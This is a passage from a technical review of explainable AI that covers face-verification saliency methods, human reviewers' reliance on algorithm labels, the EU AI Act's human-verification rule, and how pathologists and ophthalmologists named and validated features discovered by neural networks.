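Changeable parts of a person's appearance, such as glasses, hats and beards, are the easiest things to find in a template, and SCOUT or FaceMINT has a feature for each. A facial examiner would give most of these little weight when comparing photographs taken years apart, though they could still be a useful warning that two faces look similar for the wrong reason.

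Demographic traits are also easy to find and seem more closely tied to identity. SCOUT's edits raised the score for eyeglasses by up to 0.93 while keeping a similarity of 0.90 with the original template. For "East Asian", the largest gain was only 0.53, and the similarity fell to 0.76. This fits Leroy and colleagues' finding that attributes that stay the same for each person affect the distances between templates most. A trait such as sex can help rule out a match but can't identify one person among millions. If strangers who share the trait also have more similar templates, they are more likely to produce false matches.

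Many features combine the two kinds. One FaceMINT feature corresponds to bald white men and another to young Asian men, so a feature that looks like a hairstyle could also carry information about ethnicity or age.

Examiners care most about stable facial structure, but it is the hardest thing to find in a template. Classifiers did worst on the shape of the nose, eyes and face, and few people in the FaceMINT survey noticed the large foreheads. Yet the networks can recognise people whose hair, glasses and expression have changed, so their templates must contain more lasting information. Leroy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who reconstructed faces from templates and concluded that the networks give priority to the jawline and facial proportions over expression and head pose.

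One possible explanation is that labels like "big nose" are too crude to describe how faces differ. Another is that the networks spread facial structure across many features, including the common ones that Rot and colleagues couldn't interpret. Examiners could test the first explanation by sorting photographs by the FISWG feature list and using those groups in place of CLIP's.

Examiners might not find the features they most want to see. They often prefer to start with the ears, but neither CelebA's 40 attributes nor Teotia and colleagues' dictionary includes ear shape. The networks in SCOUT also work on small, aligned face crops of 112 by 112 pixels. If the crop cuts off the ears, the template can't represent them.

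## Explaining a face match to an examiner

An examiner reviewing a face match needs to know why the network gave two photographs a high score. A face template can encode baldness, glasses or a jawline without any of them mattering to a particular match. An ordinary saliency map explains one image, but a match depends on two. The same photograph could match one stranger mainly because of the eyes and another because of the mouth.

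Maps of single faces also look much alike. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, note that the nose and the area around the eyes dominate almost every comparison, so highlighting them explains very little. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, set a more useful requirement, that the explanation should show which regions the network treated as similar when it accepts a pair, and which it treated as dissimilar when it rejects one. An examiner would want to see both the similar and the dissimilar regions in either case, since one unexplained difference can rule out a match.

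### Covering parts of a face

Lu and colleagues' own method, CorrRISE, covers random parts of one photograph, has the network compare it with the other, uncovered photograph, and records the similarity score. It repeats this with 1,000 masks, each made of ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels. The photographs are 112 by 112 pixels, so a typical mask hides about half of the picture. The method then calculates, for each pixel, the correlation between the score and whether the pixel was visible (1) or hidden (0).

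Suppose a pixel on the nose is visible under two masks, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and hidden under two others, with scores of 0.3 and 0.2. The correlation between visibility and score is 0.95, so the pixel goes on the similarity map. A pixel with a negative correlation goes on the dissimilarity map, because the faces match better when it is hidden. The method then covers the second photograph instead. It never covers both at once, because a network can wrongly match two heavily covered faces.

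When the researchers ran CorrRISE on a network with random weights, the maps became meaningless, as they should. Several older saliency methods fail this kind of test.

In two of the examples, the network wrongly matched photographs of different people. The maps highlighted the nose and mouth and showed no strongly dissimilar region. Like other saliency maps, they didn't show which property of those regions was similar. For photographs of the same person, the dissimilar regions were often the background or a hat, which an examiner can discount at once.

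### Tracing the score back to the pixels

The same researchers also developed a method that uses gradients instead of masks. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, call it FGGB. For each number in the first photograph's template, FGGB calculates how much that number would change if each pixel changed slightly. This gives one map per number. After scaling the maps to the same overall strength, FGGB adds them together, giving each map this weight:

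weightₖ = aₖbₖ / (|a| |b|) − t / N

Here a and b are the two templates, t is the match threshold, and N is the number of values in each template. The first term is the kth value's share of the cosine similarity, so the weights add up to the similarity minus the threshold.

If two photographs have the templates (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold is 0.5, the three numbers contribute 0.48, 0.48 and 0 to the similarity, and their weights are 0.313, 0.313 and −0.167. Apart from rounding, the weights add up to 0.46, the amount by which the similarity of 0.96 exceeds the threshold. Pixels with a positive total go on the similarity map and those with a negative total on the dissimilarity map.

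The example also shows a weakness in FGGB. The third number is 0 in both templates, so the two faces agree on it, but FGGB counts it towards dissimilarity. FGGB may therefore mark a region as dissimilar when the network found little to compare there.

To compare the methods, the researchers hid the highest-ranked pixels in steps and averaged the network's accuracy over the steps. A lower score is better, because hiding the pixels that matter should make accuracy fall quickly. CorrRISE and FGGB score about the same on similarity maps for the LFW photographs. CorrRISE does slightly better in the CorrRISE paper (23.4 against 25.7), and FGGB does slightly better in the FGGB paper (24.2 against 24.5). On dissimilarity maps, FGGB scores much better in both papers, at about 45 against about 80 for CorrRISE. An examiner would therefore have more reason to trust CorrRISE on what matches than on what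 differs. These scores measure how much the network depends on the highlighted pixels, not whether a person learns anything from seeing them.

Engineers can also design a network to be easier to explain. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) describes one that computes similarity from small patches of the face, some only 28 by 28 pixels. The nose and eyes usually mattered most in this network too, and masking them sharply lowered the scores of pairs of different people.

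### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which pixels an explanation should highlight when a network compares two real faces. In 2020, Williford and colleagues avoided this problem with a test called the "inpainting game", which uses lookalikes that differ from a real person in one known region. Starting with 561 photographs of 95 people, they used software to erase one of eight regions, such as the nose, mouth or eyebrows, and paint a plausible replacement.

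An explanation method receives two photographs of the same person and a copy of the second, altered to show a lookalike. The method has to mark the pixels in the first photograph that make it match the real person better than the lookalike. The correct pixels are those in the altered region.

The researchers score the method using an altered version of the first photograph, which the method is not given. They copy pixels from the altered version into the original at the locations the method marked, starting with the most strongly marked. If the method has marked the right pixels, the network soon identifies the face as the lookalike. The score is the share of cases in which this happens by the time the method has wrongly marked 1% or 5% of the unaltered pixels.

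| Network | Method | Score at 1% | Score at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-101 | Best earlier method | 16.7% | 62.6% |
| LightCNN | DISE | 20.2% | 58.7% |
| LightCNN | Subtree EBP | 25.0% | 64.3% |
| LightCNN | Best earlier method | 13.5% | 55.7% |

Williford and colleagues introduced both leading methods. DISE covers small parts of the photograph, concentrating on areas that an earlier method marks as important. Subtree EBP finds the units that most favour the real person over the lookalike and traces them back to the pixels. These results set the standard in 2020, but the developers of two later methods, CorrRISE and FGGB, used the pixel-hiding test, partly because the alternative requires making thousands of altered faces, which is a lot of work.

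On ResNet-101, DISE scored 72.3% for eyebrows at the 1% level, while Subtree EBP scored only 6.5%. The researchers think the network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that traces units can't separate them either. An examiner who sees a highlighted eye may be looking at evidence that came from the eyebrow.

The game is also easier than real casework. It includes only lookalikes that the network can tell from the real person, which left 543 of the 3,648 image sets for ResNet-101. Each lookalike differs from the real person in a single region, whereas two similar strangers usually differ slightly across the whole face.

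### Named regions instead of heatmaps

A heatmap leaves the viewer to work out which facial features the coloured pixels belong to. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, start with the features. Their method uses face-tracking software to divide each photograph into twelve facial regions and a background, then hides the same region in both photographs:

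ΔS = S − Sₙ

S is the original similarity between two faces, Sₙ is their similarity with region n hidden, and ΔS is S − Sₙ. Suppose a pair of faces scores 0.62, and hiding both noses lowers the score to 0.55. ΔS is then 0.07, and the method colours the noses orange, for similar. If hiding the mouths instead raises the score to 0.66, ΔS is −0.04, and the method colours the mouths purple, for dissimilar.

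The researchers tried this on two versions of FaceNet trained on different photograph collections. They first ranked the regions by their effect on the templates of 200 celebrity photographs. The background had the largest effect in both networks. It includes any hair and ears left in the picture, because the software doesn't outline them. Its large size may partly explain the ranking, but the result is still awkward for a method based on named facial features, because the background isn't one.

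The method gives small regions more weight so that large ones don't dominate the explanation of a pair, but it overcorrects. A region's weight depends on the product of its areas in the two photographs. Suppose a cheek is four times as large as an eye in both photographs, and hiding the cheek lowers the score by 0.04, while hiding the eye lowers it by 0.01. The two matter equally per pixel, but the eye's weight is 16 times the cheek's, so its contribution comes out four times as large. The numbers an examiner sees therefore depend heavily on how the face is divided into regions.

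Doh and colleagues also pasted part of one face onto the other. This raised the score, and the pasted region generally changed from dissimilar to similar, as it should. But an unaltered eye or cheek sometimes changed colour too. The researchers suggest that the networks process a face as a whole, in which case a list of separate features would oversimplify the comparison. The method also works best on two frontal photographs in similar poses, which rules out much security-camera footage.

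A follow-up paper, *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), added a version with 30 regions and a written explanation. It also multiplied each region's effect by that region's general importance to the network. With 30 regions, the top-ranked one counts 30 times as much as the last, even if hiding either would change this pair's score equally. The explanation of one match therefore partly describes how the network treats faces in general.

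Three small language models wrote the explanations. They received the similarity score and a table showing each region's contribution, but not the photographs, so their text can make the table easier to read but can't add evidence.

The researchers then surveyed 61 people recruited through Instagram, Reddit and university mailing lists. Of these, 78% preferred the named regions and 12% preferred a conventional heatmap. Among people with a technical background, about 90% preferred the regions, compared with 71% of the others. Half of the participants liked the 30-region version best. About three quarters found the explanations clear, although one participant couldn't see where a value of 64% had come from.

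The survey asked about preferences, and no participant had to decide whether two faces matched. One participant who chose the heatmap objected to translating a network's methods into human terms if the result was less accurate. The objection is fair, given how the weights affect the numbers. The survey doesn't report any facial examiners among its participants, and an examiner might care more about accuracy than clarity.

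Written explanations can also sound more informative than they are. *VerLM* (2026), a paper on explaining face verification in words, includes a sample explanation that lists an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes, a straight nose, thick eyebrows and fair skin as matching features. Millions of people fit that description. The explanation also calls a small mole in one photograph insignificant next to the overall similarity, but an examiner would want to know why the mole is missing from the other.

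### The features people rely on

An explanation in terms of eyes and noses is easy to follow because people compare faces that way. In *Reverse engineering the face space*, Abudarham and Yovel (2016) tested which features people depend on. Students rated 100 photographs of white men on 20 features, such as lip thickness and the distance between the eyes. The distance between two faces was the sum of the differences in their ratings. Other students scored the ten closest pairs at 4.2 out of 6 for similarity and the ten most distant at 1.76, so the 20 features capture much of what people mean by resemblance.

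Abudarham and Yovel tested which differences between faces people notice reliably, for instance by asking which of two faces has thicker lips. They then replaced features of a face with ones from other faces. Replacing the features that people judge reliably changed the face's apparent identity more than replacing the others. Those features, which included hair, eyebrow thickness, eye shape, eye colour and lip thickness, also varied little between photographs of the same person.

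In later experiments, networks trained to recognise faces were sensitive to the same features, while networks trained to recognise objects were not. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025) report in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features* that networks acquire this sensitivity through experience with faces, along with the ability to recognise a face from different angles.

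The overlap is reassuring, but the comparison was with students looking at neutral, evenly lit photographs. People can also change their hair and eyebrows quickly. Trained examiners instead work through the FISWG list and pay attention to ears, scars and moles. Williford and colleagues found no evidence in their visualisations that networks use scars or blemishes, and almost no response to head shape. Saliency maps could easily miss a mark that only a few people have, so this doesn't prove that networks ignore marks, but it gives examiners a reason to check them separately.

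Networks may also use good evidence that people overlook. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, edited faces by changing the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth, or by replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's. The spacing changes altered the template more in both networks they tested. The comparison is rough, because it's hard to say how many pixels of extra spacing are equivalent to a new mouth. Eye distance was among Abudarham and Yovel's 20 features but not among the five that matter most to people.

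An examiner might reject an explanation that highlighted the spacing of the eyes because it is unfamiliar, and a layperson might accept one that highlighted the hair because it seems natural. Neither reaction shows whether the feature is good evidence of identity. A feature is good evidence if it stays much the same across photographs of one person and differs between people, and researchers can measure both. Eye spacing might be good evidence in frontal photographs but poor evidence when the head turns. A network that used exactly the same features as an examiner would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the examiner would be less useful as a check.

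### Reviewing a match

At a border or in a police investigation, an algorithm usually compares the faces before a person does. In verification, it compares a traveller's face with one photograph, and a reviewer may then confirm or overrule the result. In identification, it searches a database and returns a list of candidates for a reviewer to compare with the original photograph.

Reviewers can reject true matches as well as miss false ones. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches that the algorithm had found. These matches were difficult, and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

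Those reviewers didn't know what the algorithm had decided, but reviewers at work often do. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to either a computer or another person. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of those volunteers and "different" for the rest.

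| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label could have distracted people from the faces, or it could have changed how much resemblance they required. Howard and colleagues separated these explanations with two standard measures:

sensitivity = z(true matches accepted) − z(false matches accepted)

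criterion = −½ × [z(true matches accepted) + z(false matches accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 72% becomes 0.58 and 25% becomes −0.67. Sensitivity is about 1.25 with the "same" label and 1.37 with the "different" label, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The criterion is about 0.05 with the "same" label and 0.27 with the "different" label, a difference larger than the uncertainty. People could tell faces apart about as well with either label, but they demanded less resemblance to call two faces a match when the label was "same".

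The average rating moved by 0.39 on a scale from −3 to 3. This shift is small, but for a hard pair it could change a rating from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". Labels from a computer and from a person had almost identical effects, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

Like most research on this bias, the study used labels rather than numerical scores or lists of candidates. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them. As its title indicates, people rely on the algorithm more when they are in a hurry, which is normal at a border. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found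 a stronger effect when the faces were masked.

A similarity map could have the same effect as a label. Someone who sees the nose highlighted in orange on both photographs may start looking for ways the noses agree. This risk is untested but plausible, and it suggests that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's result or its explanation.

Independent judgements are also easier to combine. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used existing results from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners, who had rated 84 pairs of faces. They put each person's ratings on the same scale as a network's scores and averaged the two. The network had an AUC of 0.947. The average was generally more accurate than either the person or the network alone if the person's AUC was at least 0.855, which is 0.092 below the network's.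 Including less accurate people mostly made the result worse than the network's alone. When the researchers used the average only for people above this limit, and the network's score for everyone else, the mean AUC was 0.969. They chose the limit using the same 73 people, so it might be somewhat different for another group. A second test also showed that people less accurate than the network can improve its results.

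The examiners in these data rated the faces without seeing any explanation of the network's scores. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether similarity maps, named regions or written explanations help professional examiners judge a match.

### The European rule on human verification

The European Union's AI Act requires human review for some systems. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one verification, such as checking that a traveller matches a passport. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where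 it would be disproportionate.

The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for systems of this kind. Anyone relying on the rule should check the amended text for the date in force.

Edakoth and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what a second reviewer adds. Their untrained reviewers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would accept only about 4% of those, but they would also both accept only 45% of the true matches, which is one reason to require training. In practice their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because lookalikes that fool one person are likely to fool another, and a "match" label on the screen would push both reviewers toward accepting. Article 14 also requires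 that the people overseeing a high-risk system can remain aware of this tendency to over-rely on its output, but awareness may not be enough, since the volunteers followed labels they had been told to ignore.

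## How experts name a feature and learn to see it

Experts who agree on the name of a learned feature may still be wrong, just as two reviewers may accept the same false face match because the same lookalike fooled them both. It helps to treat an expert's label as a measurement that contains some error and depends on how the researchers asked the question.

### Ways of asking

Experts who describe images in their own words, as in the mammogram survey, can report things the researchers never thought of. But two experts may use different words for the same pattern, so someone has to group the answers before counting them. Think-aloud studies also record people's reasoning. In *SketchXplain* (2026), 19 students and other young adults spent about an hour each identifying facial expressions from photographs, outlines, sketches and saliency maps, while saying what helped them and what was difficult.

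A checklist, like the one for MoPaDi's altered tiles, makes experts' answers easy to compare. But it also suggests answers to the experts and gives them nowhere to record anything unexpected.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) combined a rating form with free description. Pathologists looked at groups of similar patches from bowel tumours. On the form, they rated the amount of tumour, connective tissue, fat and immune cells from absent to high, and graded the tumour and any scarring. They also described the patches in their own words. One description begins with "out of focus regions", which presumably came from the free text because the form had no field for focus. Blur comes from the slide or the scanner, not from the disease, yet patients with more of these blurry patches tended to get lower risk scores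 from the network. The link was statistically significant in only one of two sets of patients.

Blinded rating works better once a feature has a name. Experts see a mixed set of images and judge which ones have the feature, without being told the answers. This gives an error rate, which a free description can't. But the experts already know what to look for, so they may never mention that a different name would fit better.

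A panel can contribute knowledge that isn't in the images, as Google's panel did when it traced an odd result to a screening programme's referrals. But its members hear one another's ideas, so five people who accept a good explanation haven't formed five independent opinions. Having them write down their own answers first at least shows how much they agreed before the discussion.

### Agreement beyond luck

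Two pathologists who agree on 90% of tumours may or may not be doing well, depending on how common the feature is. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier to compare dermatologists with melanoma classifiers, corrects for this. Suppose pathologists A and B each examine the same 100 tumours:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: absent | 5 | 75 | 80 |
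| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 75 = 90 tumours. If each had picked 20 tumours at random, both would have said "present" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and "absent" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would have agreed on 68% by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining 32% that they achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

Most of the tumours they agreed on were ones where neither saw the feature. At least one of them saw it in 25 tumours, and both saw it in only 15 of those.

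With a rarer feature, 90% agreement can be no better than chance. If two pathologists each find the feature in five of 100 tumours, but never in the same ones, they still agree on the other 90. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

A high kappa doesn't make a label correct, because two people who have learned the same wrong rule can agree perfectly. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as how long the patients lived.

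### A danger sign found by a network

The history of the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF (adipose tissue is fat), includes both kinds of check. It began with the network in Wulczyn's study, which trained on patches from in and around the tumours of 3,652 patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer in the archives of the Medical University of Graz. The network learned to give higher risk scores to patients who died of the cancer sooner, without labels for which tissue patterns were dangerous. On two further sets of 1,239 and 738 patients, its AUC for death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 and 0.69.

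To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers used a second network, which had learned to judge how similar ordinary photographs are. It computed embeddings for 100,000 patches, and an algorithm used these to sort the patches into 200 clusters, assigning each patch to the cluster with the nearest centre. For each patient, the researchers calculated what percentage of their patches belonged to each cluster. These percentages explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in the first set of patients and 80% in the second. Standard clinical information, such as the tumour's grade and its spread to lymph nodes, explained 18% in both.

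The cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small clumps of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers named it TAF. The survival network gave TAF patches an average score of 2.76, while no other cluster averaged more than 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading blood or lymph vessels, a well-known danger sign, averaged 1.03. The percentage of TAF patches alone predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did (an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the network).

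TAF predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category, so it wasn't just a measure of how deep the tumour had grown into the bowel wall. Depth was an obvious explanation because doctors already know that deeper tumours are more dangerous, and fat lies on the far side of the wall.

It is less clear what the survival network itself detects. The clusters came from the other network and may not match any feature inside the survival network. The high scores show that it treats these patches as dangerous, but not whether it responds to the fat, the tumour cells or their combination.

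### Teaching the feature to people

Wulczyn and colleagues next tested whether people could recognise TAF. Two pathologists and three colleagues who weren't anatomic pathologists studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then labelled 200 new ones, half of them from the TAF cluster. The pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

An answer counted as right if it matched the clustering algorithm's. If the algorithm had put a patch without any tumour cells into the TAF cluster, a pathologist who rejected it would have lost a point, which may be why medical training gave no advantage. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, which gives a kappa of about 0.87 if each labelled about half the patches "TAF".

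Scoring a patient is harder than recognising a patch, because a patient's tumour may fill many slides. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the harder task on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, 119 with stage II colon cancer and 139 with stage III. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience, studied the examples from Graz and discussed some practice cases. Each then examined all the tumour slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes or the other pathologist's scores. They recorded TAF as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

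They gave the same score to 72% of the patients. When the only question was whether TAF was widespread, they agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80), the same agreement and kappa as in the example above. They settled their disagreements together before anyone compared the scores with survival.

The results come as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, patients in one group are dying at twice the rate of those in the other. After adjustment for cancer stage, the hazard ratios for death from any cause were:

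| Extent of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 (comparison group) |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) |

Only widespread TAF clearly raised the risk, although the two middle groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Within six years, 40 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died, compared with 71 of the other 195. The hazard ratio was still 1.79 after the researchers also accounted for age, sex, tumour grade and several other factors.

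The main analysis, planned in advance, combined "several places" with "widespread" and gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause (interval 1.07 to 2.25). The hazard ratio for death from the cancer itself was 1.86, but this could be due to chance, because there were only 36 such deaths and the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62.

L'Imperio and colleagues point out that pathologists agree less about some features they already use than about TAF. Earlier studies of cancer in the lymph or blood vessels found kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides. The comparison makes TAF scoring look somewhat more reliable than it may be, because the two TAF raters worked at the same institution and had practised together. The hazard ratios also come from the raters' consensus scores, and a pathologist working alone would probably predict survival a little less well.

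### Fat nearby or fat in contact

Other pathologists had meanwhile found a very similar feature without a network. They called it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". In SARIFA, at least five tumour cells, or one tumour gland, touch fat cells directly at the tumour's growing edge, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, the five-cell minimum distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding, another danger sign, which involves clusters of up to four cells.

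Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), who included members of both teams, compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They found direct contact in 117 of the 175 TAF patches that Wulczyn's team had published, and in none of the 125 patches from other clusters. All 25 patches nearest the centre of the TAF cluster showed contact, but only 16 of 25 random ones did. In many of the TAF patches without contact, tissue separated the tumour from the fat. In a few, what looked like tumour cells was actually inflammation or a knot of nerve cells.

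An expert who named the cluster from its most typical patches might therefore have called it "tumour touching fat", which would be wrong for about a third of the published examples. Direct contact with fat may still be a better sign of poor survival than the broader feature. Among 138 American tumours without direct contact, survival was not significantly worse for the 45 that had TAF, though there was a slight trend in that direction and a larger study might find a difference.

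Among 196 American tumours, TAF was associated with worse survival. But the researchers had counted every tumour with direct contact as having TAF, so those tumours may account for the result.

The evidence for direct contact has grown since. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01) for death from the cancer. For death from any cause, the hazard ratio was 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68) across five groups with 4,545 patients. Agreement on the feature was high, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.92, perhaps because "touching" is a clearer rule than "near". All the studies were retrospective, and the team that proposed the feature carried out several of them.

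A second survival network also seems to respond to this kind of tissue. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* that it gave higher risk scores to tumours with TAF and to those with direct contact. A network that predicts spread to the lymph nodes identified a related feature, a cluster of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, the paper on that network, warns that one cluster may contain several different patterns, so that no precise definition fits every patch.

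All this makes it likely that fat next to a tumour matters, but the four-step TAF score still appears to rest on 258 patients and two pathologists. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no case in which pathologists routinely used a tissue feature discovered with a deep network.

### Fourteen guesses about the retina

Pathologists could describe TAF as soon as they saw it. Ophthalmologists had a harder problem with a network that distinguishes male from female retinas, because they can't do this themselves and didn't know what to look for. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used the network to generate guesses, which they then tested on new photographs.

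They trained it on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. Its AUC was 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from another. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

The researchers then looked at saliency maps and at photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network. The maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The photographs made more "male" gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper, more prominent disc. The researchers used these impressions to write down 14 differences they could measure.

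In 100 new photographs, nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. The researchers tested those nine in another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five remained significant. In men, the vessels had greater total length, more branches and more nodes (the points that connect the branches), and they covered more of the retina's upper quadrant on the temple side. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

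The first round eliminated a brighter disc, a sharper disc edge, and greater vessel coverage of the whole retina and of the two quarters nearest the nose. The second round eliminated a larger disc, greater vessel coverage of the lower quarter on the temple side and of the macula (the central area), and a smaller vessel-free zone at the centre. Some of these differences could still be real but too small to detect, especially in the first round.

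The optic disc shows why the measurements were necessary. It looked more prominent in the "male" images, but the researchers couldn't confirm that men's discs are larger, brighter or sharper. The disc may still have stood out more for another reason, since a darker surrounding area would make the same disc more prominent.

The five successes overlap, since a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and nodes. The measurements show only that male and female eyes differ in these ways, not that the neural network uses the differences.

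Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists picked the male eye from a pair 51.6% of the time and 31 non-experts did so 52.0% of the time, neither distinguishable from guessing. The training was a short presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took about 15 minutes. Afterwards the ophthalmologists did much better, improving by 2.63 standard deviations. Some of the improvement may come from cues they picked up during practice rather than from the five named differences.

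### What people like in face explanations

Whether people can learn to use a feature is a demanding test of an explanation. Researchers studying face networks have often asked people what they find helpful, which is an easier test. John and colleagues surveyed 101 people, of whom 48.5% worked with deep learning and 35.6% had used or built explanation methods. The researchers don't mention any facial examiners.

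The participants saw explanations of networks that predict gender, age and expression from faces. For eight questions, such as why a network predicted that a man was in his forties, they chose whichever explanations helped most. The options were a saliency map made by covering parts of the face, a picture reconstructed from the network's activations for that face, and a synthetic image that strongly activates part of the network.

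Most people preferred the saliency maps, and the reconstructed picture usually ranked above the synthetic image. People who had used or built explanation methods were the exception. Those who had built both deep networks and explanations preferred the synthetic images to the maps. John and colleagues suggest that maps give a useful overview, while synthetic images show developers the inside of the network. They conclude that researchers should design explanations with the people who will use them.

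These are preferences, so they don't show that anyone understood the networks better. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), an earlier paper from John's group, measured people's performance instead. The researchers hid the parts of a face that a map marked as important and asked 154 people whether the face was male or female, or whether it was happy or sad. A map scored higher when people made more mistakes.

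This is more objective, but it rewards maps that mark what *people* need. If a network judges gender from a photograph's background, an accurate map would mark the background. People would answer easily without the background, so the map would get a bad score.

### Good stories and small groups of raters

People are good at finding a theme in almost any set of pictures. John and colleagues note that some system of categories will fit even a random set. They describe an early experiment in which images that activated random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as images that activated single units. (Network Dissection, which accepted only concepts from a fixed list, found the opposite.)

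A good precaution is to include random sets without telling the experts which they are. If experts name the random sets just as confidently, their names for the real ones mean little. In one test of the ACE method, people saw four image pieces from a discovered concept and four random pieces from the same class of images. They chose the group they found more meaningful and described it in a word. Delavari's approach is stricter because an explanation has to predict a measurement in images that nobody used to form it.

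Experts may also prefer what they already know. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that current dogma can keep experts from forming new hypotheses about what an image shows. They approve familiar signs quickly and may give an unfamiliar one an old name. Experts could easily have labelled TAF "deep invasion" if Wulczyn and colleagues hadn't compared tumours of similar depth. It also helps to ask experts for a free description before giving them a checklist, and to hide the network's answer from them.

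The usual statistics can hide the problem of having few raters. The confidence interval for TAF's kappa accounts for chance in which tumours were studied, but not in which pathologists scored them. A third pathologist might read "widespread" quite differently. To find out, researchers could give the written definition and training images to pathologists at several other hospitals who had never discussed the feature with its discoverers, and have them score the same slides. Each pathologist could score only some of the slides, as long as their sets overlapped enough.

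In many of these studies the raters are also authors, including the experts in the mammogram survey, all five people who took Wulczyn's recognition test and both pathologists in Monza. How much this matters depends on whether they could influence the result. The Monza pathologists may have hoped that TAF would predict survival, but they didn't know who had died, so they couldn't bias the scores in its favour. Google, which had helped to develop the network and paid for part of the study, took part in its design, but its employees didn't have access to the complete data. An author who decides whether a set of patches "shows a recognisable pattern" can influence the result directly, because that decision is the result. For such judgements, the raters should come from outside the team, and the random sets matter most.

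## Whether seeing features helps people catch a faulty model

Experts who can name a network's features may still fail to notice that it relies on a shortcut. An explanation that helps an auditor also may not help a clinician. The auditor has plenty of time to examine the network with thousands of images before a hospital starts using it, while the clinician sees one patient's image and the network's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide quickly whether to believe it.

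### Planting a shortcut

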